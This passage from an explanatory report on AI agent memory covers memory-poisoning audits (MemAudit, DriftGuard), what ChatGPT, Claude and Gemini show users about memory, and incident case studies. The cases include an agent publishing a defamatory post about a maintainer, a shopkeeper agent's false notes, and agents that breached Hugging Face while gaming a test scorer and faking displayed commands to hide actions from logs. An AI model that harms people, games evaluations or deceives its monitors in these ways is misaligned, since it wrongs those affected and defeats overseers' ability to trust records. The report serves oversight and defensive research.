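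$$\text{CAS}(m_i)=\sum_{j}s_{ij}\,c_{ij}$$

where the sum covers the entries related to $m_i$, $s_{ij}$ measures how similar entries $i$ and $j$ are in meaning, and the weight $c_{ij}$ measures how far they conflict. After putting both scores on a common scale, the auditor computes

$$\text{DS}(m_i)=\alpha\,\widetilde{\text{CMIS}}(m_i)+(1-\alpha)\,\widetilde{\text{CAS}}(m_i)$$

with $\alpha=0.6$ by default.

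Suppose the purchasing agent has ordered brackets from Delmar, which finance never cleared. It retrieved "Delmar is an approved supplier" and "order brackets in boxes of 100", but not a third entry in the store, "finance has not cleared Delmar". When replayed without the first entry, the agent asks finance before ordering, so that entry's influence score is 1. Removing the entry about boxes changes nothing. The two entries about Delmar's approval contradict each other, so if their similarity is 0.8 and their conflict weight is 0.9, each gets a contradiction score of 0.72. Replay distinguishes them because only the retrieved one influenced the order.

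Now suppose that the agent had stored and retrieved the false entry twice. Removing either copy leaves the other in place, so the agent still orders and both copies score 0 for influence. The true entry now contradicts two others and scores 1.44, while each false copy scores 0.72. Dividing each type of score by its largest value gives these results:

| Entry | Combined score, one false entry | Combined score, two false entries |
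|---|---|---|
| Delmar is an approved supplier | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Second copy of the same entry | – | 0.2 |
| Finance has not cleared Delmar | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Order brackets in boxes of 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the second case, the auditor would delete the only correct entry about Delmar first.

*MemAudit*'s own tests show a similar breakdown. In a simulated web shop, planted entries redirected customers who wanted a toothbrush to the attacker's product in 80 to 83 per cent of attempts. After the audit, none of these attacks succeeded on any of the three models tested when planted entries made up at most 15 per cent of the store. At 24 per cent, 80 to 87 per cent of attacks still succeeded. On question answering, the audit broke down when planted entries made up somewhere between 20 and 25 per cent of the store. *MemAudit* attributes this to planted entries that support each other, and suggests restoring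 an earlier version of the store or cleaning all of it instead.

Both parts of the score mattered. With replay alone, 28 to 34 per cent of attacks on question answering still succeeded, and with contradiction alone, 32 to 49 per cent did. The results also depended on the weight $\alpha$. With GPT-4o, 34 per cent of attacks succeeded when $\alpha$ was 0.4, none at 0.6 and 29 per cent at 0.8. An investigator who had to choose the weight without examples of the attack might get much worse results than those published.

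### Using replays to train a faster detector

Replaying every retrieved entry is too slow to do while a user waits. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen et al., 2026) runs the replays in advance and trains a model to predict their results. The paper illustrates the need for replay with an agent that books flights. One of the agent's five retrieved entries looks suspicious but has no effect, while another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. Replay identifies the routine-looking entry, because the agent stops sending the user's details to the attacker only when that entry is changed.

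DriftGuard doesn't delete the entry under test. A model rewrites it to remove the suspected harmful part and keep the rest, which makes the comparison narrower. Two copies of the agent then continue from the same saved moment, one with the original entry and one with the rewritten entry. The software records four yes-or-no results:

- *Action change*: the agent's next step uses a different tool, different details or a different order of operations.
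- *Attack removal*: an attack succeeds with the original entry and fails with the rewritten one.
- *Violation removal*: the agent breaks a policy only with the original entry.
- *Task recovery*: the agent completes the user's task only with the rewritten entry.

Agents don't always behave in the same way twice, so Pan and colleagues run the comparison three times and take a majority vote on each result. Writing $y_{c,r}$ for result $c$ in repetition $r$, and $R$ now for the number of repetitions, the final label is

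$$y_c=\mathbb{1}\left[\sum_{r=1}^{R}y_{c,r}>\frac{R}{2}\right]$$

For the entry "Delmar is an approved supplier", the votes might look like this:

| Repetition | Action change | Attack removal | Violation removal | Task recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: agent asks finance, then buys elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2: agent asks finance and waits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3: agent orders from Delmar anyway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
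| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An investigator who ran only the third repetition would have cleared the entry.

The trained model then estimates the four probabilities for each retrieved entry, using only what is available before the agent acts. DriftGuard takes the highest of the four as the entry's risk and rewrites the entry if the risk reaches a threshold. Pan and colleagues measured how well it ranked entries by risk, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores the share of entries that are harmful. With an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, DriftGuard scored 0.50, 0.61 and 0.24 on three test sets. Claude Opus 5, which judged entries after seeing a few examples, scored 0.37, 0.48 and 0.13, and random ranking scored 0.06, 0.11 and 0.04.

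These scores are far from perfect because harmful entries are rare. If DriftGuard wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless entries, it catches 55 to 73 per cent of the harmful ones. By the same arithmetic as for the store of 1,000 entries, only 19 to 46 per cent of its flags would be correct. Its ranking also became much worse without the record of what the agent had done so far in the task, with its score falling from 0.61 to 0.47 on one test set. This supports the earlier point that a reader often can't judge an entry without knowing the situation in which the agent uses it.

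DriftGuard did well as a defence in its developers' tests. On Mem2ActBench, one of three sets of tasks, between 47 and 77 per cent of attacks succeeded with no defence, depending on the type of attack, compared with 10 to 14 per cent with A-MemGuard and 3 to 5 per cent with DriftGuard. The agent also completed more of its ordinary tasks with DriftGuard. But the risk threshold for these tasks was only 0.033, so the software could rewrite an entry with an estimated chance of causing trouble of about 3 per cent. An overseer would need copies of the original entries to know what the agent had stored.

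### The limits of replay

Testing every retrieved entry at every action takes many reruns. A task with 10 actions and four retrieved entries needs 10 original continuations and 40 altered ones, or 150 in total with three repetitions. Pan and colleagues found that direct replay was about 20 times slower than their trained detector, which added 1.5 seconds to a task. The detector's ranking score on one test set rose from 0.58 when trained with one repetition to 0.61 with three, and didn't improve with five.

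Blame is harder to assign when entries act together. If two entries are each enough to cause the harm, as in the duplicate example, removing one at a time doesn't prevent it, so neither is blamed. If the harm requires both, removing either prevents it, so both get full blame, even if one is an ordinary true fact. An investigator could test combinations, but four entries have 15 and ten have 1,023. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their training data, which change one entry at a time, don't capture such interactions.

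Replay also needs a situation that the investigator can safely recreate. DriftGuard restores a saved copy of the agent's tools and surroundings, which is easy in a test. A purchasing agent that emails suppliers and pays invoices would need a simulated mailbox and payment system. Without them, the replay would place the disputed order again. If nobody logged which entries the agent retrieved, *MemAudit* can work out the probable ones, but only by running the same search over the same store. If the agent has since merged or deleted entries, the search may return different ones.

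*MemAudit* also depends on somebody noticing a harmful act first, and it treats an act as harmful only if the act meets a definition written for that task. In the web shop, the definition was that the agent reached the attacker's product and bought it. A replay that shows no effect clears an entry only for the request tested. The note about urgent-looking emails, for example, would have no effect until such an email arrived.

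Sometimes no memory entry caused the behavior. An investigator could check this first by rerunning the task with the memory store empty. If the purchasing agent then asks finance before ordering, something in its memory made it skip the check, and removing entries one by one or in groups may find the cause. If the agent still skips the check across several runs, the cause must lie outside the store, in the request, the agent's program or the model's weights, and editing the notes won't fix it.

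## What users of commercial assistants can see and correct

The researchers who ran these experiments could see an agent's whole memory and change any entry, but people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Gemini can see only what the company displays. Whether they catch a bad entry depends on how complete the display is and whether they read it.

### What ChatGPT displays

ChatGPT's memory began as a list and is now mostly a summary. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's post announcing the current system, in April 2024 ChatGPT began writing short "saved memories" during conversations, and users could read them one by one. A year later OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that builds memories from many past chats. The current system, which the technology site Thurrott dates to 4 June 2026, relies on that process, and users review the results on a summary page.

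The background process also revises memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". If the user cancelled the trip and never told ChatGPT, the revised memory could be false. Liu and Zhao measured the same kind of change, from planned to done, in their rewriting experiment.

Users can check a list of saved memories entry by entry, but they can't tell from a summary how much is missing. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* called the summary a "high-level view". It may leave out details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. Those sources can include past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can return to the older list where that option is available. One person on OpenAI's community forum, in the thread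 *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, had used the list as a "lightweight configuration layer" and found the change to a summary very disruptive.

Users have several ways to correct ChatGPT's memory, and most leave something behind:

| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the summary | The remembered information | The original chat, file or email |
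| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less often | The original source |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that memory | Mentions of the same information in past chats |
| Deletes a chat | The conversation disappears | Any saved memory that ChatGPT made from it |
| Turns off the use of chat history | OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
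| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The information in the summary disappears and memory stops | The chats |

Suppose a user asks for a dinner menu and mentions that a guest has coeliac disease, and ChatGPT wrongly remembers that the user has it. The user can type a correction into the summary, but the dinner chat still exists, and the background process might draw on it again. Using "Don't mention this again" could make the error harder for an overseer to notice, because ChatGPT might keep leaving bread out of the user's recipes without giving the reason.

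ChatGPT may also list sources below a response, such as the past chat or saved memory that contributed to it. This gives users some evidence of what influenced the response, which a list of memories can't provide. OpenAI warns that the sources may not include every factor that shaped an answer. OpenAI also uses limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even when the user has turned memory off.

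### What Claude and Gemini display

Anthropic moved Claude towards separate memory entries the same summer. On 25 August 2026, it began letting users see everything Claude remembers "topic by topic" and edit or delete any of it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Anthropic's *How does Claude’s memory work?* explained that month that Claude saves these topics during a conversation instead of summarising it afterwards.

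By default, Claude doesn't save information about sensitive topics such as health, religion and political beliefs, so it shouldn't save the mistaken note about coeliac disease. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, lists information that Claude won't save even if the user changes that setting, including government identification numbers and criminal history.

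The topics don't cover everything Claude can draw on. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explained that users on paid plans can have Claude search their past conversations. Claude could find the dinner chat this way and misread it again, even though no topic mentions the disease. Each project also has its own memory and summary, so a user with five projects has six places to check.

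Users can pause or reset Claude's memory. Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*, which describes a version that wrote daily project summaries, notes that a reset can't be undone. A reset would remove a bad entry along with any evidence of how the entry had affected other topics.

Gemini showed no stored details to the accounts that *FORGETMENOT* tested in June and July 2026, but it revealed some of them when asked. Users could open a new chat and ask what Gemini remembered.

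All three assistants offer a kind of chat that adds nothing to memory. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user has to choose it before the conversation starts, which doesn't help someone who only later regrets mentioning something. Options also vary by subscription and country, and an employer's administrators may control them, so two users of the same assistant may differ in what they can inspect.

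### Memory that providers withhold

A provider may hide memory because users would object to it. In April 2025, the programmer Simon Willison quoted Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Microsoft's Bing, as saying that his team had first planned to let users see and edit their profiles. The team found that people were "ridiculously sensitive", so it "had to hide" the profiles. Parakhin's example was a user who denied having the "narcissistic tendencies" that the profile recorded.

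This is one person's recollection of one product, and it doesn't show that other companies do the same. But it shows how a provider can have a reason to hide the entries that most need checking. A user who disputes a judgement about their character may be right, and hiding the profile prevents the objection without correcting any error. The assistant can still act on the hidden profile, so the memory is opaque to the user even though it is stored as text.

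Willison made a similar complaint in 2025 about ChatGPT, which automatically added details of previous conversations to each new chat. He wanted to know what the model was receiving. He preferred Claude's design at the time because it searched past chats through tool calls that the user could see. The August 2026 design saves topics without being asked, so users now have to check the topics as well as the searches.

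If an assistant does not show users a list of its stored memories, they can ask it for one. Anthropic uses this method to import memories from other services. Willison noted in March 2026 that the import feature is a prompt that the user pastes into the old assistant, telling it to list every stored memory without summarising and then confirm that the list is complete. The user sees only what the old assistant reports and cannot check whether anything is missing.

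### What users' donated histories contain

OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details that users "have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". The October 2026 help page also includes details that ChatGPT saves as useful context. Two studies of real accounts found that almost all saved memories were details ChatGPT had saved as useful context.

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed the histories of 80 ChatGPT users. The users had obtained their data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and donated it to researchers. To find the memories, the researchers:

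1. searched for messages from "bio", the internal tool with which ChatGPT saves memories, that confirmed an update
2. traced each confirmation back to the message in which ChatGPT had used the tool, which contained the text of the memory
3. found the user's message just before it
4. searched that message for requests, using words such as "remember", "store" and "forget".

This produced 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 people. The researchers found a request to save the entry in only 84 cases. ChatGPT had saved the other 96 per cent without a request that they could detect.

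In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, published in September, Zaman and Hoque (2026) used a similar method on histories collected in February 2026 from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They found 7,051 memory updates from 766 people, about 95 per cent of them automatic. Their search covered English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings. The trigger words that Dash and colleagues give as examples are English, but 30 of their 65 users with memories mainly used other languages, so their search may have missed some requests. The similar result from the broader search suggests that missed requests don't explain the high share of automatic updates.

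A user may never learn that ChatGPT has saved something to memory. When Zaman and Hoque tried the feature themselves, the "memory updated" notice didn't appear every time. The stored text could also make a temporary problem look long-term, as in a note that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough".

Many of the entries are more personal than a list of preferences. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify them and found psychological information in 52 per cent. Most of this was about what people wanted, but some was about their feelings or beliefs, such as a user's fear of failure in career decisions. The model also classified 28 per cent of entries as containing personal data under European law, and 7 per cent as containing data in specially protected categories such as health. Human annotators agreed with the model 93 per cent of the time on psychological content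 but only 74 per cent on personal data, so the psychological figure is more reliable.

### How well the entries match what users said

Dash and colleagues report that 84 per cent of the memories are directly grounded in what users had said. This figure is easy to misread, because it comes from counting shared words. Write $T(m)$ for the words in memory $m$ and $C$ for the text that the researchers compared it with. The match rate is

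$$\text{match}(m,C)=\frac{\text{number of words in } T(m) \text{ that also appear in } C}{\text{number of words in } T(m)}$$

The average was 47 per cent when $C$ was only the message that led to the memory. It rose to 63 per cent with the user's earlier messages in the conversation, to 70 per cent with earlier memories from that conversation, and to 84 per cent with memories from all past conversations.

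Adding old memories to $C$ can raise the match rate without adding any support. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded "User likes Nirvana." If an earlier memory was "User likes Thai food", the rate would change as follows:

| Text that the memory is compared with | Matching words | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Give me bands like Nirvana" | Nirvana | 1 of 3 |
| The same message and "User likes Thai food" | User, likes, Nirvana | 3 of 3 |

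The user's taste in food is not evidence of whether they like Nirvana. ChatGPT wrote the earlier memory, although it is phrased as if in the user's own words, so two of the three matching words came from ChatGPT.

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate whether each memory followed from the user's conversations. It classified 77 per cent as repeating or paraphrasing what the user had said, 14 per cent as reasonable inferences, and 9 per cent as having weak or no support. The 65 users had an average of 32 entries each, so about three entries per person were doubtful. Some of these may be sound, because the model didn't have access to files that users had uploaded.

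The study can't show whether the memories were true, because the researchers didn't ask the participants. It traced only what the bio tool had saved, so it missed anything ChatGPT inferred from chat history without using that tool. The 80 participants were regular users recruited online. Most were men, and nearly all were from Europe or the United States. Neither study describes the summary that OpenAI introduced in June 2026.

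### What assistants disclose beyond the display

To measure what a memory display leaves out, researchers need to know what the assistant was told. For *FORGETMENOT*, published in November 2026, researchers invented two people with 83 personal characteristics, such as an unusual medical condition or hobby, and mentioned these characteristics to five assistants during ordinary tasks. They then deleted the chats but left the stored memory in place. To check that memory, they read the display where there was one, asked what the assistant remembered, and asked about each characteristic by name.

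The table gives the share of the 83 characteristics that each method found. The figures for specific questions are derived from the gaps reported in the audit.

| Assistant | On the display | "What do you remember about me?" | Specific questions | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% | 81% |
| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 30% | 34% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 35% | 40% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% | 31% |
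| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% | 59% |

On average, asking specific questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the characteristics than the display did. The gap was 31 points for ChatGPT, 30 for Gemini and zero for Claude. Even Claude's display was incomplete, containing 21 of the 26 characteristics that the three methods together found.

Asking a general question revealed much less than a display did. Claude mentioned only 5 characteristics in reply, fewer than a quarter of those it displayed. Specific questions worked better, but someone who doesn't suspect that ChatGPT has recorded a coeliac diagnosis won't ask about one. Direct denials weren't reliable either. In one example, Copilot denied having stored a user's date of birth, then revealed it in response to a differently worded request.

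In a second version of the test, the invented users pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this". The average gap grew to 25 points. Copilot began to display memories, and its gap fell to 18 points, but Gemini's rose to 42 because it still displayed none.

The audit ran in June and July 2026 and used free accounts and only two invented people. OpenAI was introducing its summary to paying users in the United States at the time, and Anthropic changed Claude's display in August, so current displays may perform differently. OpenAI acknowledges that deletions take time to have full effect, so some answers may have drawn on chats that the researchers had already deleted. The gap therefore doesn't prove that companies keep a separate hidden store. Either way, the assistant could still use information that the display omitted.

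### Whether people look

The donated histories offer some evidence of what people do about their memories, rather than what they say they do. In Dash and colleagues' study, 25 people made at least one detectable request about memory, so at least 40 of the 65 people with memories never made one. The 766 people in Zaman and Hoque's larger sample made about 327 such requests. These figures measure attention only indirectly, because a user may read the list often and find nothing to change, or delete entries in the settings without mentioning them in a chat.

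Xu, Ding and colleagues surveyed 146 people who had wanted an assistant to forget something, collected 179 incidents, and sorted the information involved into 15 categories. Only people who had had such an experience could take part, so the survey can't show how common it is. Earlier research that the paper reviews found that users often have an incomplete idea of what assistants remember, are surprised by what they find, and misunderstand what deletion does. Their surprise is a sign that they hadn't been checking regularly.

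In one earlier study, people rated a chatbot with memory more favourably if they could see the memory than if they couldn't. That is a good reason for a company to offer a display, but a higher rating doesn't mean that people read the entries critically, and a display might reassure even users who never open it.

The same limit applies to FENCE, a tool by Xu, Ding and colleagues that keeps whole categories of information out of memory using rules the user sets once. Fifteen people compared it with ordinary memory settings and described it as easier to use and more trustworthy. They liked not having to manage each memory. But such rules reduce the amount of checking, and the participants' opinions don't show whether they would have noticed a false entry.

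Measuring how closely people check an assistant's memory would require a different experiment. Researchers could, with consent, add a few harmless false entries to people's memory lists and record how many people opened the list, how soon they did so, and how many corrected the entries. They could compare those results with how much each person said they trusted the assistant. None of the studies described here did this.

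Until someone does, a rough calculation shows how quickly the chances fall. Let $d$ be the probability that a false entry is on the display, $o$ the probability that the user opens the display before the entry does harm, and $r$ the probability that the user then recognises it as false. The probability of catching it is

$$P(\text{caught})=d\times o\times r$$

In the audit, ChatGPT's display contained 33 of the 67 characteristics that the researchers found by any method, so $d$ is about 0.49. If half of users look in time ($o = 0.5$) and nine in ten of those recognise the error ($r = 0.9$), they catch about 22 per cent of false entries. If everyone looked in time, they would catch only about 44 per cent. The values of $o$ and $r$ are guesses, and the display may show false entries more or less often than it showed the true ones in the audit.

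### Facts about the user and aims of the agent

Users know their own lives, which gives them an advantage over the paid reviewers in Zou and colleagues' study. A reviewer would have no reason to doubt an entry saying that a user has coeliac disease, but a user who doesn't have it would reject the entry at once. The same is true of a job they never held or a band they don't like. Users can also correct many of the errors a model makes when it records a question or an ignored suggestion as a preference. Psychological entries are harder to judge, since people can be wrong about themselves, but users can at least say that they never told the assistant such a thing.

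Users can sometimes catch a planted entry because they know their own preferences. Suppose a web page causes an assistant to record that its user prefers GreenLoaf, a brand of gluten-free bread. A user who has never heard of GreenLoaf would know the entry was wrong, but not how it got there.

A change in the assistant's goals is much harder to see. The summary in OpenAI's announcement covers a user's work, hobbies, travel and community activities, but has no section for the assistant's goals. If training had given the assistant a tendency to recommend GreenLoaf, every fact on the page could still be correct. The user would have to notice the pattern in the recommendations, which might look like ordinary advice.

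Each user also sees only one account. A slight preference for GreenLoaf would be hard to detect in one person's shopping but obvious in the combined recommendations to a million people. The provider could examine those combined recommendations, and so could an outside auditor if the provider gave it access, but no user could from a personal memory page.

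## Reports from agents whose notes were read after something went wrong

People who use a commercial assistant see only the page that the company provides. After a few AI agents failed, someone with better access read their notes and published the contents. One agent ran a shop, another played a video game, a third attacked a volunteer programmer in public, and about 700 others took part in hacking a company while trying to cheat on a test. The notes help explain what happened. Whether they could have served as a warning depends on when the agent wrote them, who could read them, and whether a reader would have noticed anything wrong.

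### The shopkeeper's imaginary meeting

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on business tasks, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the agent Claudius. According to Willison in *Project Vend*, they told it to make a profit and gave it a notes tool, web search, and Slack, an office messaging app, for talking to customers.

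On 31 March, Claudius described a business deal with a Sarah from Andon Labs who did not exist. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that when a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to switch suppliers. It then claimed to have signed contracts in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next day it promised to deliver orders in a navy blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to email Anthropic's security team several times.

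Then Claudius realised that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting in which the security team told it that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a real person. The meeting never took place. Claudius gave the joke as its explanation and went back to running the shop.

A reader who had only these notes would conclude that Anthropic had played a trick on Claudius. Staff knew otherwise because they could ask the security team. The note is still a fair guide to what Claudius was treating as true. It may have helped the agent recover, or it may equally have been a by-product, written after the date had already changed the agent's behaviour. Replaying the day without the note would help to show which.

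Reading the notes more often would not have given staff earlier warning, because the strange messages began on 31 March and Claudius did not write the note until 1 April. Deleting the false note at once might even have removed what the agent was using to get back to work, though one episode isn't enough to tell. Anthropic still called the episode a "strange identity crisis" in its December 2025 follow-up, *Project Vend*.

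### The game player's impossible goal

Also in 2025, an independent developer broadcast Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing *Pokémon Blue*, a game in which the player explores a map and trains creatures to fight. Willison notes that Google's report on the model includes six pages of analysis of the broadcast. The game was too long to fit in the model's context. About every 100 actions, according to The Decoder, the program summarised the earlier messages, and the model also kept a list of goals. Although this was all one long run, the summaries and goals served the same purpose as agent memory between sessions, because they replaced messages that the model no longer had.

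Breunig (2025), in *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building*, describes what happened when a false statement got into Gemini's goals while it was playing Pokémon. A thirsty guard in the game blocks the way until the player brings a drink. In a later remake the drink is tea, which the original game doesn't contain. Gemini came to believe that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it. Google's researchers called this kind of failure "context poisoning" and found that it left the model "fixated on achieving impossible or irrelevant goals". It also led to odd strategies. The agent sometimes let all its Pokémon faint so that the game would move it to the nearest Pokémon Center, at the cost of half its money, when it could have tried to walk out.

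Of the four cases, this one would have been the easiest for a reader to catch. Anyone who knew the original game would immediately reject "find the tea", much as a user would reject a note about a disease they don't have. The harm also built up hour by hour, so even a late correction would have saved time. The developer was watching and occasionally stepped in, for instance to limit the use of an escape item, but says that the agent received no direct hints. Removing the tea goal from the notes would have been a hint, so the goal lasted partly because the project was meant to find out how far the agent could get by itself.

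Some of the agent's bad play did not come from its goals. Once the context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history, and in tense moments it sometimes stopped using its route-finding tool. Someone who saw it walking in circles would have had to check the goal list to see if a false entry was the cause, and would often have found nothing wrong.

### The coding agent's personality file

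Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a change to the code, and Shambaugh rejected it because it came from an AI agent. Willison (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent replied with a link to a roughly 1,100-word blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

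The agent's operator came forward anonymously that month. In The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator calls the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent, MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, a program that stores an agent's personality and instructions in plain-text files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a university research group, explains that OpenClaw puts these files into the prompt every time the agent wakes up, so the agent doesn't choose whether to read them. The agent can also edit them.

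Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reprints in full the most important file, SOUL.md, which the operator released. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructs it to have strong opinions, support free speech, and not stand down or let people or other AIs intimidate it. It has one "real rule", against being obnoxious and leaking private information, and allows everything else. The closing line invites the agent to update the file as it learns who it is.

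The file makes the attack easier to understand, but Shambaugh still can't say for certain who was responsible. He estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent researched, wrote and published the post without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that there was no autonomous agent at all. The agent's speed and its 59 hours of continuous activity support the first explanation. But the operator is anonymous, could have invented the whole account, and has supplied no logs beyond the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code.

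The origin of the file's wording is just as unclear. "Your a scientific programming God!" contains a mistake that a person would be more likely to make than a model, while other lines read like a model's prose. The operator doesn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added or changed. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and might have picked up some of its attitudes there. A given line could therefore be an instruction from the operator, a goal the agent gave itself, or something it picked up on Moltbook. The purchasing agent's "approved" entry raised the same problem. A version history would probably have shown where the lines came from.

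The operator had made some provision for oversight by telling the agent to blog about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of dealing with messages. But the blog was public, so the operator could read posts no sooner than anyone else, and they did not review this one before it appeared. When the agent asked how to handle comments, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. After the attack, they told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six more days.

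Reading SOUL.md sooner might not have helped much, because, as Shambaugh observes, the file is strikingly unremarkable. It contains no malicious instructions and none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. To foresee the attack, a reviewer would have had to imagine an agent with that personality and its own blog having its code rejected. Requiring approval before each post would have been a more reliable safeguard, because the reviewer would have seen the attack itself.

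Shambaugh's account also shows the risk of relying on an agent's own description of its memory. MJ Rathbun published its own copy of its configuration, which matched the operator's version except that the last several lines were missing, including the invitation to edit the file.

### The message board shared by 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone, and many had impossible tasks. Agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared software repository. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.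 Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

The agents used the board much like a shared memory. When a reset wiped an agent's recent work, its messages stayed on the board, and agents that started later could build on them. The agent that started the board passed a dossier of its research to a newcomer with the same task. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the habit to training, where agents had left notes in shared places, "often as a form of external memory", and other agents had come across them.

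OpenAI's staff came across the boards several times before anyone connected them with Hugging Face:

| Date in 2026 | Who found out | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a board | Agents went on using it |
| 27 June | Incident responders, following up an alert about network activity | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5–6 July | Responders investigating an outage | They took the repository offline, kept its stored data and rebuilt it, but leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the board existed or mattered |
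| 19–20 July | Responders to a new alert | They stopped the test and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages |

*OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (Axios, early August 2026) reports that OpenAI had cleared the first message board by 6 July and believed it had fixed the problem, but agents set up a new one on 8 July. OpenAI notes that the model behind most of the activity had been in training while the first board was available. Deleting the messages could not undo what the model had learned about leaving them. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate.

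The board, read afterwards, showed that hundreds of agents had worked out within hours how to produce the codes that would count as correct answers. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any code they had obtained improperly. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Most activity on the board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack therefore went into getting round a check that wasn't running. The attack grew out of this work, mainly as a way to learn how the scorer operated.

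OpenAI describes the motive differently, saying that the models tried to find or steal the solutions. It also reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, whereas Wijk and colleagues found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs. Even with an enormous readable record, the two groups gave somewhat different accounts of what the agents had wanted and what they had managed to hide.

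The record was large and hard to read. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and used roughly $400,000 of computing credit that OpenAI supplied free. They had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These AI auditors missed data, invented differences between datasets, and tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators also made mistakes, such as thinking until their third visit that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was an agent's name.

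Some of the record was false or missing. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, agents had made the record display one command while they ran another. Every instance the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but a successful deception would have been harder to find. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of systems that would have let them alter it. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had altered it. Outsiders also could not replay the agents' decisions, because OpenAI had locked away the model that made most of them.

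### Whether earlier reading would have stopped the attack

The timeline in OpenAI's report suggests there was time for a warning. Agents first wrote to the July board about 60 hours before they extracted internal data from Hugging Face's servers. About 19 hours before the extraction, an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials that it had found on the public internet. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day ahead. OpenAI made this judgement about its own system after the event, and the outside investigators did not check it.

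A reader would not have needed all 70,000 messages. If a share $p$ of the messages are alarming, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none of them is

$$(1-p)^n$$

By 10 July, most messages on the board were about ways to trick the scoring process. If half of them were, a random sample of ten would miss them all about once in a thousand tries. In the earlier example of a store with 10 planted entries among 1,000, a random sample of ten would miss every planted entry about 90 per cent of the time. Sampling therefore works well when much of what an agent writes reveals the fault, but it is likely to miss a single inconspicuous entry.

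The sampler would first have had to know where to look, because the agents stored their messages as folder names, and only 1.2 million of the roughly 20 million entries in OpenAI's copy belonged to the board. Individual messages were strings of capitals and abbreviations that made little sense out of context. But the agents were supposed to be isolated, so any message was a sign of trouble, whatever it meant.

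Staff had that sign on 27 June, when they identified an improvised message board but let the test continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The last of the five conditions for a useful audit is that somebody looks. This case suggests that whoever looks must also understand how serious the finding is and be able to stop the agent. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

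### Explaining afterwards and warning beforehand

| Agent | When the revealing entry appeared | Who could have read it in time | Likely value of reading sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudius | A day after the first strange messages | Nobody | None for this episode |
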